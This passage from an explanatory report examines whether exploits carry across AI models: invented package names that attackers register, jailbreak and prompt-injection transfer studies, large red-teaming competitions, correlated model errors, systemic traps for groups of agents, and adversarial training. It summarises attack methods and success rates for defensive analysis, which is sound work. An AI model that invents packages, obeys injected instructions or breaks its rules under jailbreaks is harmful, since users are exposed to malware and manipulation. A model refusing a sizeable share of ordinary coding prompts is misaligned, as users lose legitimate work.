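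The models rank differently depending on whether one counts package mentions or answers. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among its package mentions but the lowest share of answers containing an invented name. The share of answers was low partly because the model refused or failed to produce usable code for 31.5 percent of the prompts, and those answers could not contain invented names.

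The models repeated their mistakes, which an attacker needs them to do. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned nonexistent packages 1,098 times but used only 605 different names. Of the 2,282 names that the five models invented, 104 came from all five. These made up less than 5 percent of the names but 42 percent of the mentions, so an attacker who concentrated on shared names would reach far more users than one who picked names at random.

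Churilov suggests that the models learned some of these names from the same public tutorials and documentation, or extended a real naming convention too far. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by one character. But attackers cannot use some of the names, because an organization controls the namespace or PyPI prohibits the name.

About six months after generating the code, Churilov checked whether anyone had registered these names. People had registered 25 of the 2,282, or about 1 percent. One of the packages contained malware, which npm removed, and another was an empty placeholder that its publisher described as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The list of 104 shared names had accidentally been public during this time, but only one of them was registered, so publication had no visible effect, though the test was too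 small to rule out a moderate one.

The models suggested at least 23 other packages that had previously hosted malware, which the registries later removed. This does not prove that attackers chose those names because of language models, since attackers were registering misspelled package names long before models wrote code.

The problem is worse in some smaller models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7 percent for Python across eight models, several of them very small. Giving the models retrieved information before they answered reduced the rate to 11.5 percent.

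A package can exist and still be unsafe. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a detection program flagged 179 of 823 package names suggested by coding models that run on a user's own computer. About half of the flagged names did not exist. The rest existed but had suspicious descriptions or other registry data, which does not prove that they were malicious. An existence check would also miss a name that a model invented and an attacker then registered.

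## Do jailbreaks and injected instructions carry from one model to another?

Some habits appear in only one model and others in many. GPT-4.1 favored the top left corner of a shopping page and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, but all five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names. Researchers have measured transfer between models most thoroughly for jailbreaks and the prompt injections described earlier. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, so injections are the greater worry for people who rely on agents.

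### The claim of universal jailbreaks

In 2023, Zou and others reported jailbreaks that were universal, meaning the same text worked for many harmful requests, and transferable, meaning text developed on open-weight models also worked on commercial ones. If this had held generally, an attacker could have developed a jailbreak on a downloaded model and then used it against almost any chatbot without further work.

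Later results were much less consistent. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, describe transfer as unpredictable and sometimes hard to achieve, especially against models with heavy safety training. The dispute is now only of historical interest because the 2023 models are several generations old, but researchers still had to explain why a jailbreak transfers to some models and not others.

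### Similar models and easy targets

Angell and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how a model represents its input internally. If so, models with similar representations should share the flaws. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 inputs, and each model answered every input ten times. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave.

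To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal activity at the end of each prompt. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts that produced the closest activity in that model. If G₁ and G₂ are the sets of all these links in the two models, then

similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

which is the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. Each model has a million links. If two models have half a million in common, their similarity is 500,000 / 1,500,000, or one third. Since all the prompts are harmless, the result does not depend on what the models refuse.

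The researchers measured transfer by comparing a jailbreak's strength on one model with its success on another. Strength is the average score over the ten answers on the first model, and success means that at least one of the ten answers on the second model scores 0.5 or more. They then calculated the probability that a jailbreak that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first model than one that failed on the second. A probability of 0.5 means that strength on the first model doesn't predict success on the second, and a probability of 1 means that it predicts success perfectly.

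The researchers measured jailbreak transfer in both directions between 20 models, which gave 380 combinations, and averaged the two directions for each pair. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, and some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Similarity between models may also be a cause of transfer. When the researchers made models more alike by training one on another's answers to harmless requests, jailbreaks transferred better between them. A developer who trains a model on the output of another company's model may therefore give it some of the same weaknesses.

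But this measure shows little about how often jailbreaks work. If only ten of the 10,329 inputs succeeded on the second model, and they were the ten strongest on the first, the score would be a perfect 1 even though the success rate was 0.1 percent.

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, measured success rates directly while developing a defense. They used one automated method to produce jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests on each of 20 older open-weight models, then tried these jailbreaks on the other models. Within families of related models, jailbreaks transferred more often when the models were more similar (rank correlation 0.91), but across families they transferred somewhat less often when the models were more similar (−0.34). Three other measures of similarity also correlated positively with transfer within families and negatively across them.

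The correlation of 0.91 excludes one model, Hermes-2, and falls to 0.78 when that model is included. The researchers left it out because jailbreaks developed on it worked well on related models, but jailbreaks developed on those models seldom worked on it. Excluding a model because of its transfer results is questionable in a study of transfer.

Most of the remaining correlation reflects a contrast between families. The average transfer rate was above 29 percent in all 15 pairs within the Mistral family, but below 20 percent in the 11 pairs within the other two families. A measure of only whether a pair belonged to the Mistral family would therefore correlate at about 0.86 with the transfer rates. The published rates, averaged by family and excluding Hermes-2, suggest that something else matters more than similarity.

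| Jailbreaks developed on | Success on other Mistral-family models | Success on other Llama-family models |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-family models | 48% | 9% |
| Llama-family models | 43% | 8% |

A jailbreak's success depended much more on the model it was used against than on the model it was developed on. Jailbreaks developed on Llama-family models worked more than five times as often on Mistral-family models as on other Llama-family models. NeuralChat, a Mistral-family model, gave harmful answers to 60 to 82 percent of the jailbreaks from each source, while Llama-3 did so for no more than 1 percent from any source. Some of the successes on NeuralChat may not be transfer, because these rates do not show how often it would have answered the same requests without a jailbreak.

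Differences in how hard the models are to jailbreak also help explain the negative correlation between families. On one of the study's measures, which runs up to 100, the Llama family scores 72 to 84 for similarity to Qwen and Yi but only 8 to 14 for similarity to the Mistral family. But Qwen, Yi and most of the Llama family were hard targets. Jailbreaks transferred between the Llama family and those two models 8 percent of the time on average, compared with 26 percent between the Llama and Mistral families.

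The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Angell and colleagues compared different jailbreaks on the same target, which largely removes the difference between easy and hard targets. Wertheizer and colleagues compared success rates across targets, and those rates depend mostly on that difference. Similarity may help predict which jailbreaks will carry over, while the target's resistance mostly determines how many do. Differences in resistance could also explain some of the mixed results since 2023, because the same jailbreaks would have transferred broadly to NeuralChat but hardly at all to Llama-3.

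### Weaknesses from shared data

Another way to predict transfer is to consider where a weakness comes from. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between weaknesses that many models learn from the same text and weaknesses specific to one model.

They call a prompt data-specific if it is likely to occur with a harmful response in natural language generally. Developers train different models on much of the same text, so such a prompt should work on many of them. A model-specific prompt is unlikely to occur with a harmful response in natural language, but one particular model has a quirk that makes the combination likely. Let q(x) be the probability that prompt x occurs with a harmful response in natural language, and let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the corresponding probabilities in two models. Then the two kinds of prompt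 satisfy

data-specific: q(x) ≈ p₁(x) ≈ p₂(x)

model-specific: q(x) < p₁(x) and p₁(x) ≫ p₂(x)

Hu and colleagues developed prompts for Llama-3-8B and tried them on five other models, two of which were versions of Llama-3-8B with added defenses. Prompts from a method meant to find data-specific weaknesses carried over much better than prompts from two methods the researchers class as model-specific.

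The distinction is partly a matter of definition, since a model-specific prompt must work much better on one model than on another. Nobody knows the true probabilities of natural language, so researchers can only estimate which kind of prompt they have. Wertheizer and colleagues used a method that Hu and colleagues class as model-specific, yet its jailbreaks often worked on the Mistral family, whichever model they came from. Prompts tailored to one model can apparently also work on another that is poorly defended.

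Still, the distinction helps show when users could escape an exploit by switching agents. Switching should help against a quirk such as GPT-4.1's preference for one corner of a page, but much less against something that many models learned from the same text, which may explain some of the package names that all five models invented.

### Attacks on strong models carry further

The largest tests of transfer come from competitions in which people attack AI agents for prizes. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their own rules in 44 simulated situations. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded and that participants got every model to commit every kind of violation they sought.

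About 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded. The paper's own average is 12.7 percent because it counts user sessions, and a session can include many attempts. Instructions hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for direct requests in the chat.

The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. After one attempt per violation, the models had committed between 20 and 60 percent of the violations. After ten attempts, most had committed nearly all of them. The results were similar for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which participants had never attacked, so the attacks did not depend on the models in the competition. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, one of the organizers put the transfer rate at 15 to 50 percent, depending on the model.

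Models from the same developer tended to fail on the same attacks, but some attacks worked across developers. One of them, barely changed between tasks, produced 45 to 58 percent of the violations on three of Google's Gemini models and 33 percent on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks that beat the more robust models usually worked on the less robust ones too.

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 shows this last pattern more clearly. After it ended, the researchers chose 2,679 of the successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them on all 13 competition models and two others.

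These attacks worked 53 percent of the time on Qwen3 VL, 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 percent on Opus 4.5. The rates are higher than in the competition because every attack in this pool had already worked on at least one model, and the pool includes the attacks originally aimed at each model. The attacks worked 16 percent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two additional models, far less often than on its predecessor.

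The researchers also sorted the attacks by the model they had originally beaten.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | more than 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

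Attacks transferred from strong models to weak ones much more often than from weak to strong. Judging by the first row, an attack did not always work again even on the model it had originally succeeded against. A transfer rate between 44 and 81 percent is therefore not far from what one might expect from rerunning the attacks on their original target.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. But a robust model also filters out weaker attacks, and the stronger ones that succeed should work on more models whether or not they exploit a shared weakness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* takes this second view, proposing transfer as a rough measure of an attack's strength.

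The researchers found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that had worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This is strong evidence of a shared weakness, because one person could reuse the same idea across many scenarios and models with only small changes.

Other features of the competition could have exaggerated transfer. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. An attack that the researchers treat as originating on Opus 4.5 might have first succeeded on a weaker model, which would make its success there unsurprising. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results.

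The sample from the most robust model, Opus 4.5, is also small. Only 44 attacks had succeeded against it, so each transfer rate in that row has a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points, and more if some attacks are similar. The gap between 44 percent and 0 percent is still much too large to be due to chance.

Differences in the number of attackers are less likely to explain the ranking of models. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most models, and the researchers found no clear relationship between the number of attackers and the success rate. The organizers switched off extended reasoning for most models, which may have affected the results. Kimi K2 failed on 35 percent of the selected attacks without reasoning and 30 percent with it.

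Capability explained little of the difference, and the developer and its training methods seem to matter more. The correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85 percent on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, however, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, at 0.5 percent for Opus, 1.0 percent for Sonnet and 1.3 percent for Haiku.

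Users therefore have some reason to compare models before choosing one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which worked on the study, makes this point in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. A robust model would have protected users from nearly all the attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL, but switching from Opus 4.5 to another model would have offered little protection from the 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5.

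### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan, the AI security company that runs the competition, held further rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It also worked with Anthropic and the British and American government institutes on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that work in many situations. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service, reports that this benchmark replaced the one from the 2025 competition, on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score. The older attacks had beaten nearly every agent little more than a year earlier, but had become too easy a test for some.

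The new attacks were harder to resist. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
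| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The attacks had some success on every model, but the highest success rate was about 22 times the lowest. Rates also varied among models from the same developer, with attacks succeeding more than twice as often on GPT-5.6 Luna as on GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's developer is therefore only a rough guide to whether an attack will carry over.

Repeated attempts helped the attacker less than they would have if each attempt were independent. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 38 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 20 percent. This is probably because the model fails repeatedly in some situations and hardly ever in others. An attacker's chances therefore depend heavily on whether they have found one of the weak situations.

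The benchmark may understate how vulnerable the best-scoring models are. Anthropic helped develop it, and after the March 2026 study, Gray Swan gave developers the attacks that had succeeded against their own models. A low attack success rate may therefore partly reflect training on similar attacks. The benchmark also tests only a fixed collection of attacks, and someone who studied Opus 5 in particular might find others that work.

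In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an automated attacker trained on GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded against the more robust GPT-5.6 Sol only 2.9 percent of the time with one attempt and 7.3 percent with ten. Although the two models belong to the same family, this result matches the competitions, where attacks rarely transferred to stronger models.

Reflection AI ran an even simpler test on 11 recent open-weight models, including its own, Beam. It used the same injected message for all of them in two sets of simulated office and everyday tasks, with 949 and 560 trials per model.

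| Model | Success in first set of tasks | Success in second set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 45.4% |

The four models not shown all had rates below 5 percent. One of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra, completed few tasks even without an attack, so its rate was low partly because it often failed to act at all.

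DeepSeek V4 Flash and its successor, V4.1 Flash, had very different results, so an exploit can stop working from one version to the next. Even on a single model, Muse Glimmer, the same message succeeded nearly six times as often in one set of tasks as in another. Reflection AI cautions that a rate of zero applies only to this message in these tasks. An attacker who adapted the message to each model might well do better.

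Evidence on universal jailbreaks of recent models is more limited. Anthropic reports that an outside team, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Claude Fable 5.1, with its safeguards in place, to help with forbidden cybersecurity tasks. The team found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across different tasks on the same model, and each approach that achieved anything was specific to one task. The test did not cover the other half of the 2023 claim, that a jailbreak developed on one model would also work on others.

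## Does uniform deployment multiply the loss?

An exploit that works on one model does limited damage if few people use that model and the exploit fails on others. The total loss therefore depends on how many users share a model and how well exploits transfer between models. When Geer and colleagues warned about Windows, copies of Windows shared nearly all their flaws. AI agents come from many companies and could differ much more.

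### How many products rest on the same models

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. Chosen from 95 candidates, all were general-purpose products that could act with little supervision and had either attracted wide public interest or come from a major company. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, 13 were platforms for automating business tasks, and five operated a browser, phone or computer.

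Staufer and colleagues write in their introduction that nearly all of these agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. In their detailed findings, they say only that the majority do, because Chinese developers run their own models and five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China. Nine products let customers choose among model providers. Others don't; HubSpot's agents for businesses, for example, run only on OpenAI models.

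A company that replaces one agent with another may therefore get one that runs on the same model. Staufer and colleagues warn that shared models are potential single points of failure, since an outage, a price rise or a decline in one model's safety would affect every product built on it. They also see an advantage, because evaluators can concentrate on a few models.

But the index counts products, not users, so it does not give any model's market share. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test how the agents behave. Two products built on the same model can have different instructions, tools and safeguards, so an exploit that works on one may fail on the other.

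### How often models make the same mistakes

Using several models offers less protection if they tend to fail on the same cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

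| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The rates expected by chance differ because HELM questions have three wrong options, while most of the Hugging Face questions have nine.

After allowing for other differences, the researchers found that models from the same company agreed on more of their mistakes than models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, the researchers estimate that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. This rises to about 74 percent for two models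 one standard deviation more accurate.

Some models made nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A customer who used both as a safeguard would have gained almost nothing on these questions.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés for real job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using different models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, that figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. Some of the rejected applicants were probably a poor match for the job, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole gap.

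In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. In its simplest form, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, of questions. If they actually agreed on 91 percent, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The version that Goel and colleagues used, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of the probability each model gives to each option.

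The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Their preliminary analysis suggests that using a different type of network may not be enough to prevent this, much as it did not stop the Go programs from misjudging rings.

### The dispute over baselines

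In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (February 2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan question how monoculture is measured, arguing that "too much agreement" has no meaning until someone decides how much agreement to expect. Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan had both helped develop the case against monoculture, Garg through the study by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan through the 2021 hiring model.

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, so that each of two models has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly, and half are hard, so that each has a 10 percent chance. Both models are right half the time overall. A baseline that uses only accuracy gives a 50 percent chance that they are both right or both wrong on a given question. In fact this will happen on 82 percent of both the easy and the hard questions, even if neither model's answers influence the other's and they share no particular flaw.

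Jo and colleagues therefore added question difficulty to the baseline, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives the probability that model j answers question i correctly as

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The researchers then measured how much the models' results still moved together after subtracting these predictions. On the same two leaderboards, most of the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

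Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty. They concluded that it did not explain their trend because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. But they compared easy and hard questions, which is a different test from including each question's difficulty in the baseline.

The new baseline has its own weakness. The method infers how difficult a question is for language models from how many of the tested models get it wrong, because this isn't known in advance. If all the models have the same blind spot, the method counts the questions that expose it as hard, and the results don't show the flaw.

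Jo and colleagues showed this by changing which models they analyzed. When they included only OpenAI's models on HELM, those models appeared nearly independent, although they probably share much of their design and training. As they added other companies' models, the OpenAI models began to look alike. The same thing happened with 40 closely related random forests, programs that predicted people's incomes. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

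Jo and colleagues accept that there is some monoculture among the Hugging Face models, because the models fell into two clusters that matched who had developed them, and differences in subject knowledge did not explain the clusters. They consider the question open for HELM, whose models are less varied.

Much of this dispute matters less for exploits than for judging whether models are too similar. If two models fail on the same case, an adversary can use it against both, whether the cause is a shared quirk or a problem any model would find hard. The important figure for users of both models is how often they fail together, which does not depend on a baseline. Exam questions are only indirect evidence about exploits, because nobody designed them to make a model fail. The competitions in which people attacked agents provide more direct evidence.

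Measures of forecasting error can also exaggerate how similar models are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro takes as a sign that they work almost like a single forecaster. But Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened, two forecasters who independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. Their errors would be larger than the models', so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the example shows that forecasters can have highly correlated errors without thinking alike.

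All three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and this simpler result is better evidence of a shared habit.

### Alike in details, different in approach

Agents can also resemble one another in some ways and not in others. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs that people had submitted to 285 machine-learning contests on Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Burtch compared the programs in each contest using one measure of the literal code, such as variable names, and another of what the code was meant to do.

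After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the code grew more alike, but Burtch found no significant change in how similar the approaches were. The code converged most in routine matters such as variable names, loading data and drawing charts, and did not converge in the choice of machine-learning algorithm.

The clearest example is the seed, an arbitrary number that programmers set so that a calculation involving chance gives the same result each time. Many had long chosen 42, a joke from the novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from roughly 42 percent when ChatGPT appeared to 91.9 percent in May 2026.

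Burtch suggests that people tell an AI assistant which method they want but leave the details to it, so the details converge on the assistant's defaults. This fits the invented package names described earlier, since programmers often leave the choice of package to the model. If Burtch is right, shared habits will matter more as people delegate more decisions.

The finding may not hold elsewhere, because contests reward people for doing something different from their competitors. In contests where more of the code appeared to come from AI, the approaches were also somewhat more alike by one of Burtch's two measures, though the effect was about half as large as for the literal code.

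### An illustrative calculation

None of these studies measures how much money or work users would lose to an exploit, but a simple formula shows how market share and transfer combine. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose an adversary develops an exploit against one model. That model handles a share s of all encounters with the exploit, and the exploit succeeds against it with probability p. Against every other model, it keeps a fraction t of that success, so its probability of success is tp. The expected share of encounters that end in a loss is then

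sp + (1 − s)tp = p(s + t(1 − s))

If p is 10 percent, the formula gives the following results.

| Models in use | Loss if t is 5% | Loss if t is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One model shared by everyone | 10% | 10% |
| Four families with 25% of encounters each | 2.9% | 7% |
| One family with 70% and three with 10% each, exploit aimed at the largest | 7.2% | 8.8% |

With four equal families and little transfer, for example, the loss is 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75) = 0.02875, or about 2.9 percent. Uniform deployment therefore multiplies the loss by about 3.5 when exploits seldom transfer, but by only 1.4 when they often do.

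Unequal market shares remove much of the benefit of variety. In the last row, users can still choose from four families, but an adversary who targets the most popular one reaches 70 percent of encounters even if the attack doesn't transfer to the others. The number of available models is therefore a poor measure of how well variety protects users.

The value of t also varies across real exploits, because attacks transfer from robust models to weaker ones much more often than the reverse. If an exploit was developed against a robust model, t can exceed 1, because the exploit may succeed more often against weaker models than against its original target.

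### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the adversary develops only one exploit. If the adversary develops a separate exploit for each of the four families, each with a 10 percent success rate, the attack again succeeds in 10 percent of all encounters. In that case, variety makes the attack more work to develop but does not reduce the harm.

The extra expense may still be enough to prevent the attack. Suppose there are a million encounters, each success earns the adversary $1, and an exploit costs $40,000 to develop. If everyone uses the same model, the exploit earns $100,000 and is worth developing. With four equally common model families and a t of 5 percent, it earns only $28,750, so an adversary motivated by money would not develop it. If t is 60 percent, it earns $70,000 and is profitable again. An adversary who wants to cause harm, or who can develop exploits very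 cheaply, would be harder to deter.

Repair speed also matters. One developer can repair a shared hosted model for everyone at once, but with four families, four developers must each discover the problem and fix it. In the example where t is 60 percent, the varied market loses 7 percent of encounters instead of 10, but it loses more in total if the exploit lasts more than 1.43 times as long as it would in a uniform market. When t is 5 percent, the exploit would have to last about 3.5 times as long. Variety is therefore a poor substitute for quick repairs when exploits transfer well.

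The average loss also doesn't show whether losses happen at the same time. Suppose each model has a 10 percent chance of failing completely in any given month. If everyone uses one model, it fails for all of them in one month out of ten, on average. If users divide equally among four models that fail independently, the average loss is still 10 percent, but all four models fail together in only one month out of 10,000. But at least one of the four fails in about 34 percent of months.

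Someone whose shopping agent buys the wrong headphones is unaffected by whether other people's agents fail that month. But for a hospital system or a bank, simultaneous failures can be much worse than the same number spread over several years, because nobody is left to take over the work. Correlated errors make simultaneous failures more likely than in the calculation, which treats the four models' failures as independent.

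### When many agents react alike

The formula also treats each encounter as separate, but agents can interfere with one another. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had to share limited services. The agents left some capacity unused, even though they received only correct information and faced no adversary. Agents given the same input choose among the services with the same probabilities, so nothing distributes them efficiently across the services.

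A shared preference can waste capacity. Suppose 100 agents choose between two services that can each handle 50. If every agent has a 90 percent chance of choosing the first service, about 90 will go there and 10 to the second, so the services will handle only about 60 agents. If each agent is equally likely to choose either service, the services will handle about 96. Equal probabilities work best here, but they usually leave a few places empty because the agents do not coordinate.

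Deploying a wider variety of models does not always help. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that greater model diversity increased overload when resources were scarce.

An adversary might try to cause such failures deliberately. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, classifies the ways web pages and other content can mislead agents. One of its six categories is systemic traps, which work through the combined behavior of many agents. The paper argues that agents with similar training or the same underlying model are likely to react to a signal in similar ways.

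The evidence for systemic traps is uneven. The paper combines untested scenarios with results from economics, older learning programs and language models.

| Type of systemic trap | Evidence that Franklin and colleagues cite | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion, in which a signal draws many agents to one limited resource | Simple learning programs overcrowd attractive resources | That a false signal would do this to AI agents in use today |
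| Cascades, in which each agent's reaction prompts others | Trading programs amplified a market crash, and a harmful image spread from one AI agent to nearly all the others in a group | That one false report could start a cascade among financial agents |
| Tacit collusion, in which agents coordinate without communicating | Pricing programs learned to keep prices above competitive levels | That an outsider could plant a signal to bring this about |
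| Fragments, in which harmless-looking pieces combine into an attack | Hidden triggers worked when divided among parts of a single model's input | That several agents would combine the pieces |
| False identities, in which one attacker poses as many participants | Fake vehicles misled navigation apps, and simulated agents pushed language models toward a wrong consensus | How well this would work against large groups of deployed agents |

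Franklin and colleagues describe systemic traps as "more theoretical" than other kinds and call for more research. On social media, however, Franklin wrote that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that researchers had demonstrated every type, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. That claim is defensible for the six broad categories, since some systemic traps have worked in experiments, but their paper does not report a demonstration of every trap within those categories.

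Not all of these traps depend on uniform deployment. Congestion is worst when agents respond in the same way, but an attacker with enough false identities could also mislead a varied group of agents.

The market crash in the table is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered the same afternoon. Franklin and colleagues recount that a single large automated sell order set it off. High-frequency trading programs rapidly traded the contracts back and forth with each other. As prices fell, many programs reacted to the same price and volume signals by selling or withdrawing from the market, which drove prices down further, faster than people could respond.

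These programs failed together because they responded to the same signals in similar ways. They belonged to competing firms and, unlike installations of Windows, were not copies of one product. A customer who buys agents from several companies could face the same problem if the agents have similar habits and monitor the same information.

US regulators concluded that the sell order that began the Flash Crash came from a mutual fund company protecting itself against losses on its shares, not from an attacker. Prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that they said had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016. The crash is therefore good evidence that similar automated reactions can turn one large trade into a market-wide failure, but much weaker evidence that an adversary could cause such a failure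 at will.

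## Does training against known exploits hold?

Developers can try to remove an exploitable habit by attacking their own agent and training it to withstand the attacks, a method called adversarial training. This usually works against the attacks used in training, but much less well against new ones. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, describe an early example in which Gleave and others beat simulated robots with adversarial policies, then trained a robot further against one of those policies. The robot learned to withstand that policy, but a new one trained in the same way still beat it, and the robot also became worse against ordinary opponents.

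Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can happen. If the rock-heavy player described earlier trains only against an opponent that always plays paper, it will learn to play scissors every time. It will then lose every round to an opponent that plays rock, so its exploitability will have risen from 0.25 to 1 point a round. A test against the old opponent would miss this because the player would win every round, and only an adaptive attack would reveal the problem.

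Hu and colleagues describe adversarial training as choosing an agent's weights θ to minimize

average over examples (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is an input, y is the output paired with it, δ is a change an attacker could make to the input, and L is the loss, which is higher the worse the agent does. The inner step looks for the most damaging change to each example, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. A new attack may still succeed because the search missed a more damaging change, or because none of the examples resembled what the attacker used.

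### Adding known positions to KataGo's training

Go should be a favorable case for adversarial training. An opponent can only make legal moves, and a program can become harder to exploit without getting worse at ordinary Go, since perfect play would be both strong and unexploitable. Tseng and colleagues therefore tested two forms of adversarial training on KataGo.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training the program against the cyclic adversary, which wins by capturing a large ring of stones. At first, 0.08 percent of self-play games started from hand-made positions based on this adversary. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other versions of the attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but adversaries that trained further against them did much better.

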